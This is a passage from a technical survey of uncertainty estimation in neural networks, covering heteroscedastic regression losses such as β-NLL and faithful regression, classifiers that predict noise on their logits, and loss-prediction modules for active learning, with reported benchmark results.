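| 0 (Gaussian NLL) | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 (same as squared error) | 1 | 1 |

The best variance for an input is still its average squared residual, whatever the value of $\beta$. The value of $L_\beta$ does not indicate the network's quality, so Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring training with the ordinary NLL. They recommend $\beta = 0.5$ as a starting point.

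In the test with the pushed object, this setting cut the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, slightly below the 0.0068 of a network trained on squared error. Results were less uniform on the UCI datasets, a standard collection of small regression problems. The error fell from 2.25 to 1.12 for the energy needs of buildings but rose from 1.22 to 2.35 for the resistance of yacht hulls. Squared error was best, or statistically tied for best, on all 12 datasets, compared with seven for $\beta = 0.5$ and five for the Gaussian NLL.

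Improving the predicted mean does not always improve the estimate of the whole distribution. When Seitzer and colleagues trained a depth network on indoor photos, $\beta = 0.5$ reduced the error from 0.385 to 0.379 but lowered the average log-likelihood from −4.5 to −7.5. On the UCI datasets, the Student's t from Detlefsen and colleagues had the best or tied-best likelihood in 10 of 12 cases, while $\beta = 0.5$ did in 5.

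Wong-Toi and colleagues compared β-NLL with their own regularised networks. On a concrete-strength dataset, the mean squared error was 0.11 for their method and 15.0 for β-NLL. The standard deviation over six runs of β-NLL was 28.8, though, so one or two failed runs probably account for most of the gap. β-NLL did slightly better on power plant output, with an error of 0.03 against 0.04. Their method did poorly on house prices, with an error of 1.22 on targets scaled to a variance of 1, where predicting the mean price for every house would score about 1. The comparison mostly shows that β-NLL can be unstable in a large network, as one would expect, because it does nothing to stop variance collapse.

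### Separating the mean from the variance

With $\beta = 1$, the mean output receives the same pull as under squared error. The variance head still changes the shared layers that feed both outputs, however, so the mean can still suffer. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, remove this influence as well. Writing $z$ for the shared features, their loss is

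$$L = \frac{1}{2}(y - \mu)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\left[\log v + \frac{(y - \mathrm{sg}[\mu])^2}{v}\right], \qquad v = g(\mathrm{sg}[z])$$

where $g$ is the variance head. The first term is ordinary squared error and trains the shared layers and the mean. The second is the Gaussian NLL, and the two stop-gradients confine it to the parameters of the variance head. The mean goes through exactly the same updates as it would in a network without a variance head. Stirn and colleagues call a method faithful if adding the variance head does not make the mean less accurate, and theirs is faithful by construction.

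An experiment illustrates the difference with 498 points from a noisy curve between $x = 2.5$ and $x = 7.5$ and one isolated point on either side. A network trained on the Gaussian NLL quickly fitted most of the data but had a large error at the isolated point at 9.5. It raised its predicted variance there and never fitted the point. With $\beta = 0.5$ the problem was still visible. The faithful method and $\beta = 1$ both fitted the isolated points.

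The ordinary Gaussian NLL matched the lowest error on only one of 11 UCI datasets. In one of the worst cases, data from a ship's propulsion plant with targets scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the typical error was 0.53 with the Gaussian NLL and 0.025 with the faithful method.

Stirn and colleagues also report that their faithful method had the best calibration on eight of the 11 datasets, meaning that its predicted distributions contained about the right share of test targets. But they excluded every method with a significantly less accurate mean from this comparison. On Boston house prices, for example, they excluded the ordinary Gaussian NLL, which had a lower calibration error than the faithful method (0.010 against 0.030). On the same data, the faithful method's average log-likelihood was −17.4, far worse than the −0.97 of a network that assumed a constant variance of 1. A few variances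 that are much too small would produce such a low average, and the faithful method does nothing to prevent variance collapse.

The guarantee also has a drawback, since a mean that trains as if alone can never do better than a mean trained alone. Stirn and colleagues acknowledge this and give examples from CRISPR-Cas13, a system for destroying chosen RNA molecules. On one dataset, where the task was to predict how well the system works for a given RNA sequence, $\beta = 0.5$ reached a typical error of 0.272, compared with 0.279 for both squared error and the faithful method. The faithful method gives up loss attenuation altogether, even in cases like the plasma measurements, where attenuation produced most of the gain.

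Immer and colleagues proposed a different change in 2023, which leaves the distribution alone but changes what the network outputs. Instead of $\mu$ and $v$, it predicts the natural parameters of the normal distribution:

$$\eta_1 = \frac{\mu}{v}, \qquad \eta_2 = -\frac{1}{2v}$$

The mean is then $-\eta_1/(2\eta_2)$ and the variance is $-1/(2\eta_2)$. Substituting these into the Gaussian NLL gives

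$$L = -\eta_1 y - \eta_2 y^2 - \frac{\eta_1^2}{4\eta_2} - \frac{1}{2}\log(-2\eta_2)$$

with gradients

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta_1} = -r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta_2} = \mu^2 + v - y^2$$

Neither gradient involves dividing by $v$. The mean is $\eta_1 v$, so a given step in $\eta_1$ even moves the mean further where the variance is high. According to Wong-Toi and colleagues, Immer and colleagues also treat the weight penalties as a Bayesian prior and set their strength by approximating how well each choice explains the training data.

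Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, go further and reverse the weighting. They study regression in which some target values are rare, such as guessing ages from photos when few photos show people of 80. Rare ages tend to have large errors, so the Gaussian NLL gives them the weakest pull. Their loss for the mean is

$$L_\mu = \left(1 + w(y)\,\mathrm{sg}[\sqrt{v}]\right) \cdot \frac{1}{2}(y - \mu)^2$$

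where $w(y)$ is larger for rarer targets. A separate Gaussian NLL with a stop-gradient on the mean trains the variance. If $w$ is 0.5, a residual of 1 at a variance of 100 pulls with a strength of 6, which is 600 times the pull under the Gaussian NLL.

Giving more weight to examples with high predicted variance helps if the variance is high because the network has seen few similar cases. It does harm if the photo is blurred, because training then concentrates on labels that can't be predicted from the image. Zhou and colleagues give both a blurred photo and a sharp photo of an 80-year-old as causes of high predicted variance. The factor $w$ offers some protection, since it gives little extra weight to a blurred photo of someone of a common age. Their full method had the best balanced error on rare targets in two face datasets and one virus protein dataset, but it also includes a component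 that rearranges the features, so the weighting may account for only part of this result.

### Features that leave out the noise

The faithful method assumes that features learned for the mean are good enough for the variance. Jordahn and colleagues construct a case in which they are not. The input has two dimensions, and the target is

$$y = a x_1 + b x_2^2\,\varepsilon$$

with $\varepsilon$ a standard normal draw. The mean is $a x_1$ and the variance is $b^2 x_2^4$, so one dimension determines the mean and the other the noise. A network trained only for the mean has no reason to keep $x_2$. If it discards $x_2$ on the way to its last layer, no variance head on that layer can recover the noise level, and the best it can do is predict the average noise for everyone. Jordahn and colleagues call this loss of information representation collapse.

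The features can also retain $x_2$ in a form that the head cannot use. A common variance head passes a weighted sum of the features through softplus, which increases with the sum. In the example, the noise is high when $x_2$ is far from zero in either direction. A head that receives $x_2$ itself can predict a variance that only rises or only falls as $x_2$ increases, but not one that is lowest near zero. A feature such as $x_2^2$ would solve the problem.

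According to Jordahn and colleagues, a classifier is less exposed to this problem. If its logits change gradually with the input, its probabilities must pass near one half between classes, so it is automatically uncertain near the boundary. In a regression network, how smoothly the mean changes has no effect on the variance.

One response is to let the variance head change the shared features a little. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, do this for particles in the atmosphere. They want to predict properties such as toxicity from routine measurements of pollution and weather. The noise is substantial, because the same routine measurements can come from very different mixtures of particles, and each label requires laborious analysis or an expensive simulation. Their loss is

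$$L = (y - \mu)^2 + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left[\log v + \frac{(y - \mathrm{sg}[\mu])^2}{v}\right]$$

The stop-gradient protects the mean head, as in the faithful method, but the second term can still change the shared features. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 0.1, which keeps that influence small. On its main dataset, it reports a 9.6% improvement in $R^2$, the share of variation that the predictions explain, with 45.6% fewer labels. These results come from combining the loss with a new rule for choosing which samples to label, so they are weak evidence for the loss itself.

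### Variance heads on a finished network

Jordahn and colleagues leave the shared features alone and look for the missing information in earlier layers. They first train an ordinary network on squared error and freeze it. Then they attach a linear variance head to each of several layers:

$$v_l(x) = \mathrm{softplus}\left(w_l^\top z_l(x)\right)$$

where $z_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ and $w_l$ are the only new parameters. Each head learns separately, from the Gaussian NLL on held-out data. The final prediction is an equal mixture of normal distributions, one per head, which all share the frozen network's mean. Its variance is the average of the $v_l$.

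The method addresses all three problems. The residuals on held-out data are realistic, the variance cannot affect the mean, and earlier layers may still contain information that the last one has lost. The method resembles Nix and Weigend's second phase, but its heads are linear and draw on many layers, and no joint training follows.

For QM9 they used 110,000 molecules for training, 10,000 as held-out data and 10,381 for testing, and trained each network three times. To make the comparison fair, they rescaled the variances of every competing method by a constant chosen using the held-out molecules. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) and the NLL for three of the ten properties, and lower is better for both. The errors for the HOMO energy and the internal energy are in thousandths of an electronvolt.

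| Method | Polarisability: MAE | NLL | HOMO energy: MAE | NLL | Internal energy: MAE | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error, constant variance | 0.077 | −0.41 | 26.6 | −1.69 | 5.64 | −2.85 |
| Gaussian NLL | 0.044 | −1.36 | 25.4 | −1.94 | 5.89 | −2.93 |
| Natural parameters | 0.045 | −1.29 | 25.8 | −1.91 | 5.96 | −2.98 |
| β-NLL | 0.043 | −1.40 | 25.3 | −1.92 | 5.48 | −2.86 |
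| Faithful | 0.050 | −0.67 | 26.7 | −1.72 | 5.62 | −2.32 |
| Heads on a frozen network | 0.077 | −1.04 | 26.6 | −1.96 | 5.64 | −3.46 |

The frozen-network method had the best NLL on nine of the ten properties, but it beat the next-best method by 0.02 or less on four of them. The large margins, from 0.26 to 0.52, were on internal energy at two temperatures, enthalpy and free energy. These are closely related measures of a molecule's total energy, so they amount to fewer than four independent successes. A margin of 0.48, as for the internal energy in the table, means the method typically gave the true answer about 1.6 times the probability density that the next-best method did.

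The faithful method did badly, and for internal energy it did worse than a constant variance. On some properties, its more confident predictions tended to have larger errors. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that the cause is the last layer's features, which the variance cannot influence in this method.

Further tests suggest that the last layer usually still contains the information needed to predict the variance, but in a form that a linear head cannot use. Linear heads did best on middle layers and often poorly on the last. When Jordahn and colleagues put a small nonlinear network on the last layer, it closed the gap completely on ten of the 13 prediction targets they examined across all datasets. The results fit a real loss of information only for enthalpy and for estimating age from faces. The nonlinear heads had about a hundred times as many parameters as the linear ones and failed badly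 with the wrong weight penalty, so Jordahn and colleagues prefer the linear heads.

Their method did not do best on every task. On polarisability it came fourth of six. It takes its mean from the squared-error network, whose error on this property varied greatly between the three training runs, and no variance head can make up for a poor mean. On California house prices it scored 0.519, behind β-NLL at 0.434 and the faithful method at 0.494. On predicting the release year of songs, it scored within 0.01 of β-NLL.

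It also did worse on several properties when Jordahn and colleagues used the predicted variance to tell QM9 molecules from those of another dataset, Alchemy. For internal energy, where its NLL was much better, its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the Gaussian NLL. For the HOMO energy its AUROC was higher, at 0.87 against 0.68. Evidently, a model whose variance describes errors well on familiar molecules may not predict a high variance on unfamiliar ones.

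The method's main practical advantage is that it works on networks too large to retrain. UMA and AllScAIP are large models trained on about 100 million molecules to predict molecular energies. Jordahn and colleagues fitted variance heads to each on 10,000 held-out molecules, which took about an hour on an ordinary processor once they had stored the outputs of each layer. Compared with a constant variance, the heads lowered the NLL from 0.29 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.35 to −1.94 for AllScAIP. Constant variance served as the baseline because training the other methods at this scale was infeasible.

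### Whether the older methods fail

The table also shows that the ordinary Gaussian NLL, which should starve the mean, predicted the HOMO energy slightly better than squared error did and was only about 4% worse on internal energy. Jordahn and colleagues did not expect this result, and they saw no sign of starvation in any of their experiments. They think the older methods do well if training continues until the mean stops improving and the variances are then rescaled on held-out data.

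They suggest that earlier researchers stopped training too soon. Researchers commonly stop when the NLL on validation data is lowest. But as the variances collapse, that NLL gets worse even while the mean is still improving. Stopping at the lowest NLL therefore leaves the mean undertrained, which looks like starvation but is caused by the variance collapse.

That cannot explain the sine curve, because Seitzer and colleagues trained on it for a hundred times as long as squared error needed. They also found that the Gaussian NLL worked better with larger networks and higher learning rates, which could reconcile the two findings. Jordahn and colleagues worked only with large modern networks, and starvation may mainly affect networks that are small or train slowly.

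Rescaling can correct variances that are all too small by a similar factor, but it cannot create differences in variance that the head has not learned. On most QM9 properties the rival methods ranked their predictions sensibly, but on the four total energies their variances were nearly the same for every test molecule.

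## Classifiers that predict noise on their logits

A regression network needs a variance head because it usually outputs a single number, whereas a classifier already outputs a distribution. Suppose people label a certain kind of blurred photo "dog" 72% of the time and "wolf" 28% of the time. Classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the recorded label. The average loss over such photos is lowest when the network predicts 0.72 for "dog" and 0.28 for "wolf". Class probabilities can therefore express label noise that varies from photo to photo, without any extra output.

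Kendall and Gal call heteroscedastic networks for classification "peculiar models". They built one anyway because they wanted classifiers to benefit from loss attenuation, which in regression reduces the influence of noisy examples on the predicted mean.

### Averaging over noisy logits

Their task was semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. For each class $c$, the network outputs a mean logit $f_c$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_c$. The training procedure then draws $T$ sets of standard normal numbers $\varepsilon$ and forms noisy logits:

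$$u_{t,c} = f_c + \sigma_c\,\varepsilon_{t,c}$$

Each set goes through the softmax function. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability of the recorded label $y$:

$$L = -\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\exp(u_{t,y})}{\sum_k \exp(u_{t,k})}\right)$$

Sampling is necessary because nobody knows an exact formula for the average softmax of normally distributed logits. Sampling adds little computation, since the backbone runs only once and the draws affect only the logits.

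With two classes, dog and wolf, the probability of dog depends only on the margin $m$, the dog logit minus the wolf logit. It equals $\rho(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, so a margin of 2 gives 0.88. If the margin has noise with a standard deviation of 3, the average probability falls to about 0.72, because draws that raise the margin can add only 0.12 to the probability, while draws that lower it can subtract nearly 0.88.

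| | Margin 2, no noise | Margin 2, noise of 3 | Margin 0.94, no noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of dog | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Loss if the label is "dog" | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Loss if the label is "wolf" | 2.13 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Pull on the margin if the label is "wolf" | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

If someone mislabels a photo of a dog as "wolf", predicting noise on the logits cuts the loss from 2.13 to about 1.27. It also cuts the size of the loss gradient with respect to the mean margin from 0.88 to 0.34. These reductions are the classifier's form of loss attenuation. But predicting noise also raises the loss on a correct label from 0.13 to 0.33, so it lowers the average loss only where labels contradict the mean logits often enough.

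The gains in segmentation were small. The average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 67.1% to 67.4% on road scenes and from 36.5% to 37.1% on indoor photos with 40 classes.

### One probability, many variances

The last column of the table shows why the predicted variance is not a direct reading of the noise. A margin of about 0.94 without noise gives the same probability of 0.72, and so the same loss on either label, as a margin of 2 with a noise of 3. The equivalent margin comes from a standard approximation, which Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, extend to many classes:

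$$\mathbb{E}\left[\rho(m + s\varepsilon)\right] \approx \rho\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $2/\sqrt{1 + 9\pi/8}$ is about 0.94.

In regression, repeated targets at one input are enough to estimate both their mean and their variance. With two classes, repeated labels give only a proportion, which the network computes from two numbers, a mean and a variance. With $K$ classes, the labels give $K-1$ proportions, but the network outputs $K$ means and $K$ variances, so no number of labels for the same input can determine them all.

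A photo whose labels split evenly between dog and wolf has the noisiest labels that two classes allow. Its margin is zero, and noise of any size leaves the average probability at 0.5, because the noise raises the probability as often and as far as it lowers it. The classifier can therefore fit these labels while predicting a variance of zero.

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that different parameter values imply the same distribution of data and so cannot be told apart from the data. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) gives a simple example for models of yes-or-no choices. Doubling both the coefficients and the scale of the random error leaves every probability unchanged, so researchers have to assume a scale before they can estimate the coefficients. *Identifiability of logistic regression with homoscedastic error* (2015) proves that the coefficients of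 a logistic model with normal noise in its input can be recovered if the inputs are not all equal and the noise variance is known. A heteroscedastic classifier does not meet the second condition, because it has to learn its variances, which can differ for every input.

A trained network does settle on particular variances, because the same weights produce the means and variances for all inputs and cannot adjust each photo separately. How it divides label noise between a smaller margin and a larger variance depends on the architecture, the weight penalties and the course of training. This division affects learning because the two settings that both give 0.72 pull on the margin with strengths of 0.34 and 0.72. A predicted variance can therefore improve the network without measuring label noise well.

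### The noise in an ordinary classifier

*A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) connects the method to the economics of choice. It models the label as the class with the highest score after random noise is added to each class's score. If the noise is independent across classes and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the label probabilities are exactly the softmax of the original scores.

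An ordinary classifier therefore already assumes noise on its logits, of the same size for every class and input. The difference between two standard Gumbel variables has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a margin of 2 between the dog and wolf logits has a typical random error of about 1.8. A heteroscedastic classifier can change the size of that error.

With normal noise of varying size, the class probabilities have no exact formula, and picking the highest score gives no useful gradient for training. Collier and colleagues instead use a softmax of the noisy scores divided by a temperature $\tau$. A low temperature closely approximates picking the highest score, because nearly all the probability goes to it, but the gradients vary greatly from draw to draw. A higher temperature makes the gradients steadier but the approximation worse. Kendall and Gal's method is the case of normal noise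 with $\tau = 1$.

To test the effect, Collier and colleagues corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, leaving four classes clean and flipping between 10% and 60% of the labels in the other six. The best temperature was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN. Raising the temperature from 1 to these values increased accuracy on clean test labels from 85.3% to 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.2% to 95.5% on SVHN. These differences are small but statistically significant over 25 runs.

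The temperature makes raw variances still harder to interpret, because doubling the mean logits, the standard deviations and the temperature together leaves every probability unchanged. Variances at different temperatures are therefore not comparable. A network could in principle cancel any change of temperature by rescaling its outputs, so the benefit of tuning the temperature must come from its effect on training.

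### Noise that classes share

Annotators confuse some pairs of classes more often than others. Someone unsure about a photo of a dog may hesitate between two breeds, but not between a dog and an elephant. Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) therefore predict a full covariance matrix $\Sigma(x)$ for the noise on the logits in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification*.

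For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this matrix has about half a million distinct entries per image. They make it manageable with a low-rank approximation:

$$\Sigma(x) = V(x)V(x)^\top + \mathrm{diag}\left(d(x)^2\right)$$

$V(x)$ has one row per class and $R$ columns, with $R = 15$ for ImageNet. Each column acts as a shared source of noise that moves some logits up and others down together, and $d(x)$ adds independent noise to each class. Each ImageNet sample requires 15 random numbers for the shared sources and 1,000 for the independent noise.

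Even this is too large for ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with 21,843 classes, where computing $V(x)$ with 50 columns would take over 2.2 billion parameters. For such datasets, the network learns one fixed matrix of noise patterns, and the input determines only how strongly the patterns affect each class. This reduces the parameter count to 44.8 million.

The table gives results for ImageNet, ImageNet-21k and JFT, all as percentages. JFT is a Google dataset of 300 million automatically labelled images, and an estimated 20% of its labels are wrong. The scores for ImageNet-21k and JFT are average precision, which measures how well a network ranks correct labels above wrong ones when an image can have several correct labels.

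| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-21k average precision | JFT average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 45.9 | 63.1 |
| Separate noise per class, $\tau = 1$ | – | 45.9 | 63.1 |
| Separate noise per class, tuned $\tau$ | 78.7 | 46.8 | 64.1 |
| Correlated noise, tuned $\tau$ | 79.3 | 47.0 | 64.7 |

The full method gained 2.6 points on ImageNet, 1.1 on ImageNet-21k and 1.6 on JFT. Most of each gain remained when the noise was independent across classes. On the two larger datasets, independent noise did not help at a temperature of 1, so tuning the temperature was essential.

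Extra parameters do not explain the ImageNet result. When Collier and colleagues enlarged the ordinary network to the same size, its accuracy rose only to 77.1%. They also trained the ordinary network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class instead of the softmax, which raised its accuracy to 78.2%. That change achieved more than half of the full gain without predicting any variance, so it is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on noise. Adding yes-or-no outputs to the full method brought no further significant gain, and they argue from this that both changes relax the same faulty assumption about noise. Another possibility is that both mainly make training easier.

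The gain was smaller on WebVision, where accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.6%. WebVision's labels come from text found near images on the web, and one would expect a noise model to help most with labels like these. However, the architecture and training schedule differed from those used on ImageNet, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Reading the covariances

The covariances identify classes that people confuse. Collier and colleagues averaged the covariance matrices over 50,000 validation images and listed the ten pairs with the largest absolute covariance out of roughly 500,000. They include partridge and ruffed grouse (−0.46), projectile and missile (−0.44), tape player and cassette player (−0.34), standard and miniature schnauzer (0.27), and tennis ball and racket (−0.26). The classes in all ten pairs look alike or often appear in the same photo. The network learned these covariances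 from one label per image, with no record of which classes annotators had hesitated between.

The signs of the covariances are less informative. The two schnauzers have a positive covariance, and the tennis ball and racket have a negative one. Under the paper's theory, the signs should tend to be the other way round, with negative covariance for classes that substitute for each other and positive covariance for classes that appear together. The mismatch may be partly because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so noise common to all classes has no effect. Adding the same positive number to every entry of $\Sigma$ therefore changes no prediction, but it can turn a negative covariance positive.

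An approximation in the paper's appendix shows how labels push the variances up or down. Write $s_c$ for the probabilities that the mean logits alone would give. For small, independent noise and a temperature of 1,

$$\log p_y \approx \log s_y + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s_y)(1-2s_y)\,\sigma_y^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq y} s_j(1-2s_j)\,\sigma_j^2$$

Suppose the mean logits give dog a probability of 0.88 and wolf 0.12. The label "wolf" then pushes both variances up, and the label "dog" pushes both down about a seventh as strongly. These effects cancel when 12% of the labels are "wolf", as the mean logits predict. If the share of "wolf" is larger, the labels are more mixed than the mean logits imply, and the variances grow. The variances therefore correct overconfidence in the means, but nothing pushes them up where the means already match the label noise. A variance head in regression also learns from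 what the mean leaves unexplained, but there the noise always remains in the residual.

### Moving the noise to the embedding

The cost of predicting noise on the logits grows with the number of classes. Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers*, avoid this with HET-XL, which adds the noise to the embedding $\phi(x)$, before the last layer:

$$p = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{softmax}_\tau\left(W^\top(\phi(x) + \varepsilon')\right)\right], \qquad \varepsilon' \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma'(x))$$

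The existing weights of the last layer, $W$, turn the noise in the embedding into noise on the logits with covariance $W^\top \Sigma' W$, so classes with similar weights get similar noise. The size of $\Sigma'$ depends only on the length of the embedding, which is 2,048 for ResNet-152, the network in the table below. Precision is the share of images whose top-ranked class is a correct label.

| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary: parameters, precision | Noise on logits | Noise on embedding |
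| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JFT-300M | 18,291 | 95.6M, 0.429 | 171.5M, 0.444 | 104.1M, 0.467 |
| ImageNet-21k | 21,843 | 102.9M, 0.461 | 193.5M, 0.475 | 111.4M, 0.486 |
| JFT-4B | 29,593 | 118.8M, 0.508 | 241.6M, 0.512 | 127.2M, 0.517 |

On JFT-4B, adding noise to the logits takes 122.8 million extra parameters, while adding it to the embedding, as HET-XL does, takes 8.4 million. This reduction depends on having many classes. With the 1,000 classes of standard ImageNet, the embedding has more dimensions than there are logits, so HET-XL would need more parameters than the older method of adding noise to the logits.

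HET-XL improved precision less consistently with ViT-L/32, a vision transformer. On ImageNet-21k, its precision was 0.474, compared with 0.472 for the ordinary network, and its negative log-likelihood was slightly worse (5.78 against 5.72). On JFT-300M, it raised precision from 0.468 to 0.498.

HET-XL also learns the temperature as an ordinary parameter during training. These datasets are so large that the network sees each image only a few times and can hardly memorise it, so the training loss is a fair guide to performance on new images. Normally, a temperature learned this way could suit the training labels but work badly on new data. In a seven-epoch test on ImageNet-21k, the learned temperature gave a precision of 0.435, compared with 0.433 for a grid search and 0.428 for a search using 30 full training runs. Collier and colleagues found learning the temperature less useful when they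 trained for longer and overfitting became more likely.

Very few shared noise sources may be enough to model the correlations. *URL* (2023), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates that transfer to new datasets, uses only one in HET-XL because ten did no better in exploratory runs.

### Doing without samples

More recent work removes the random draws. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig replace the softmax with a logistic function for each class and then divide by the total:

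$$p_c \approx \frac{q_c}{\sum_k q_k}, \qquad q_c = \rho\left(\frac{\mu_c}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\sigma_c^2/8}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean logit. The formula needs only the variance of each logit, so one can drop the low-rank part of the covariance matrix. The time saved is modest for a large network, since drawing 1,000 samples adds about 7% to the running time of a ResNet-50, but greater for small models in embedded devices.

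On ImageNet, their versions of the heteroscedastic classifier matched or beat the softmax version in accuracy and were better calibrated. The change in training loss probably explains some of this. They train each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and they report that this improves the networks even without predicted noise on the logits, much as it did in the 2021 experiments.

The formula also shows the identifiability problem. Each class's mean and variance affect the prediction and the training loss only through the single ratio inside $\rho$, so for any variance, some mean gives the same prediction and loss.

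### Choosing one number

Rejecting uncertain inputs requires a single score, and a heteroscedastic classifier provides several options. One is the sum of the predicted variances. Another is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the noise covers. A third is the class entropy of the averaged probabilities, which does not use the covariance matrix directly. Four cases with two classes show how far these scores can disagree.

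| Mean margin | Variance of each logit | Covariance | Probability of dog | Class entropy | Sum of variances | Determinant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 9 | 20 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 10 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 29 | 110 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

The margin has a noise variance of 9 in both middle rows, because the extra noise in the third row is common to the two logits and cancels. The first three rows therefore give identical predictions with very different variances and determinants. The last row has the highest entropy and zero variance. Entropy is the safer estimate of label noise because training ties it to how often each label occurs, while the loss does not tie the variance or the determinant to those frequencies.

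Papers differ in which quantity they use to measure data uncertainty. Kendall and Gal reported entropy as their aleatoric measure for segmentation, even though their network predicted a variance for each logit. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (2025) uses the same kind of classifier but treats the variance as the uncertainty, on the grounds that the model learns higher variances for noisier inputs, which the loss allows but does not require.

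DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality*, tested the variance on photos of skin lesions. They gave a second network the photo, the predicted outline of the lesion and a map of uncertainty, and trained it to predict how good the outline was. The AUROC for detecting failed outlines was 0.855 with the variance as the map, 0.884 with the top class probability of an ordinary network, and 0.798 with no map. The variance map usually marked only a thin band around the predicted outline and missed errors elsewhere. The gap between the two maps is not large compared with the spread over five training runs, but the variance had no advantage over the top class probability, which any classifier provides.

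Entropy can be computed in more than one way. In the example with a margin of 2 and a noise of 3, the averaged probabilities have an entropy of 0.59, but the entropies of the individual draws average only about 0.31, because most draws give confident predictions. A common formula labels the 0.31 aleatoric and the remaining 0.28, which reflects disagreement between draws, epistemic. Almost half of the uncertainty would then count as lack of knowledge, although the logit noise was meant to represent noise in the labels. The literature is also divided. Collier and colleagues present logit noise as a model of aleatoric uncertainty, while Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig list the same classifier among methods for capturing epistemic uncertainty.

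For their benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of condensing such distributions into one number and reported the best, because the original papers' scores often limited performance. A heteroscedastic classifier's results on two tasks may therefore come from different scores. The choice of score sometimes makes little difference. In the 2025 experiments, three versions of entropy from one heteroscedastic classifier gave AUROCs between 0.628 and 0.635 for telling lightly corrupted ImageNet photos from clean ones. When the best score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, a comparison with "class entropy" is between the entropies of two differently trained networks, and the predicted variance is not used directly as a score.

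## How a network is trained to predict its own loss

A loss head outputs a single score, whereas users of a heteroscedastic classifier must choose between several. The head is trained to predict the main network's loss on the same input. Training already computes that loss at every step, so the head needs no extra labels.

### Ranking pairs of images

*Learning Loss for Active Learning* introduced Yoo and Kweon's module as a way to select the unlabelled examples that people should label next. Labels can be expensive, for example when a radiologist has to provide them. Yoo and Kweon expected examples with a high loss to be the most informative. Predicted loss can also be used across many kinds of task, because nearly every deep network trains by minimising a loss, whereas uncertainty scores based on class probabilities need a new design for each kind.

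For image classification, the loss-prediction module attaches to ResNet-18, a convolutional network with four main blocks of layers. Each block outputs a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where in the image a pattern occurs. The module averages each map into one number, and a small layer turns the averages from each block into 128 features. A final layer combines the features from all four blocks into the predicted loss. Making the module deeper or wider changed little.

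Yoo and Kweon tried the obvious approach of training the module to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual loss, but the module performed poorly. The losses on all images shrink as the main network learns, so the module mostly followed this overall decline instead of learning which images were harder.

They therefore compare images in pairs. Let $\hat{l}_i$ and $\hat{l}_j$ be the predicted losses of two images, where image $i$ has the larger actual loss. The pair costs

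$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\left(0,\ \xi - (\hat{l}_i - \hat{l}_j)\right)$$

with a margin $\xi$ of 1. The cost is zero once the prediction for the harder image is higher by at least 1. If the predictions are 2.0 for the harder image and 1.5 for the easier one, the cost is 0.5, and training pushes the first up and the second down equally strongly. If the predictions are the other way round, the cost is 1.5. Halving every actual loss changes nothing, because only their order enters the formula.

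Yoo and Kweon trained the module and the main network together for the first 120 of 200 epochs (passes through the training data). For the remaining 80, they blocked the module's gradients from reaching the main network.

The active-learning tests started with 1,000 labelled images, and each round added the 1,000 images with the highest predicted loss. Core-set selection, one of the rival methods, picks images that together cover the embedding space. The table gives the scores after the last round, in percent.

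| Task and score | Random choice | Core-set | Entropy | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 87.6 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Object detection, mean average precision | 71.2 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Human poses, body parts located correctly | 78.6 | 79.9 | 79.0 | 80.5 |

These results are mainly of historical interest, since they come from the small networks of 2019. On CIFAR-10, the advantage over entropy was less than half a percentage point. It was larger on pose estimation and object detection, but entropy is a weak baseline for both. The pose network outputs a heat map for each body part rather than class probabilities, so Yoo and Kweon had to pass the maps through a softmax to compute an entropy. In object detection, the entropy does not reflect errors in the position of the boxes.

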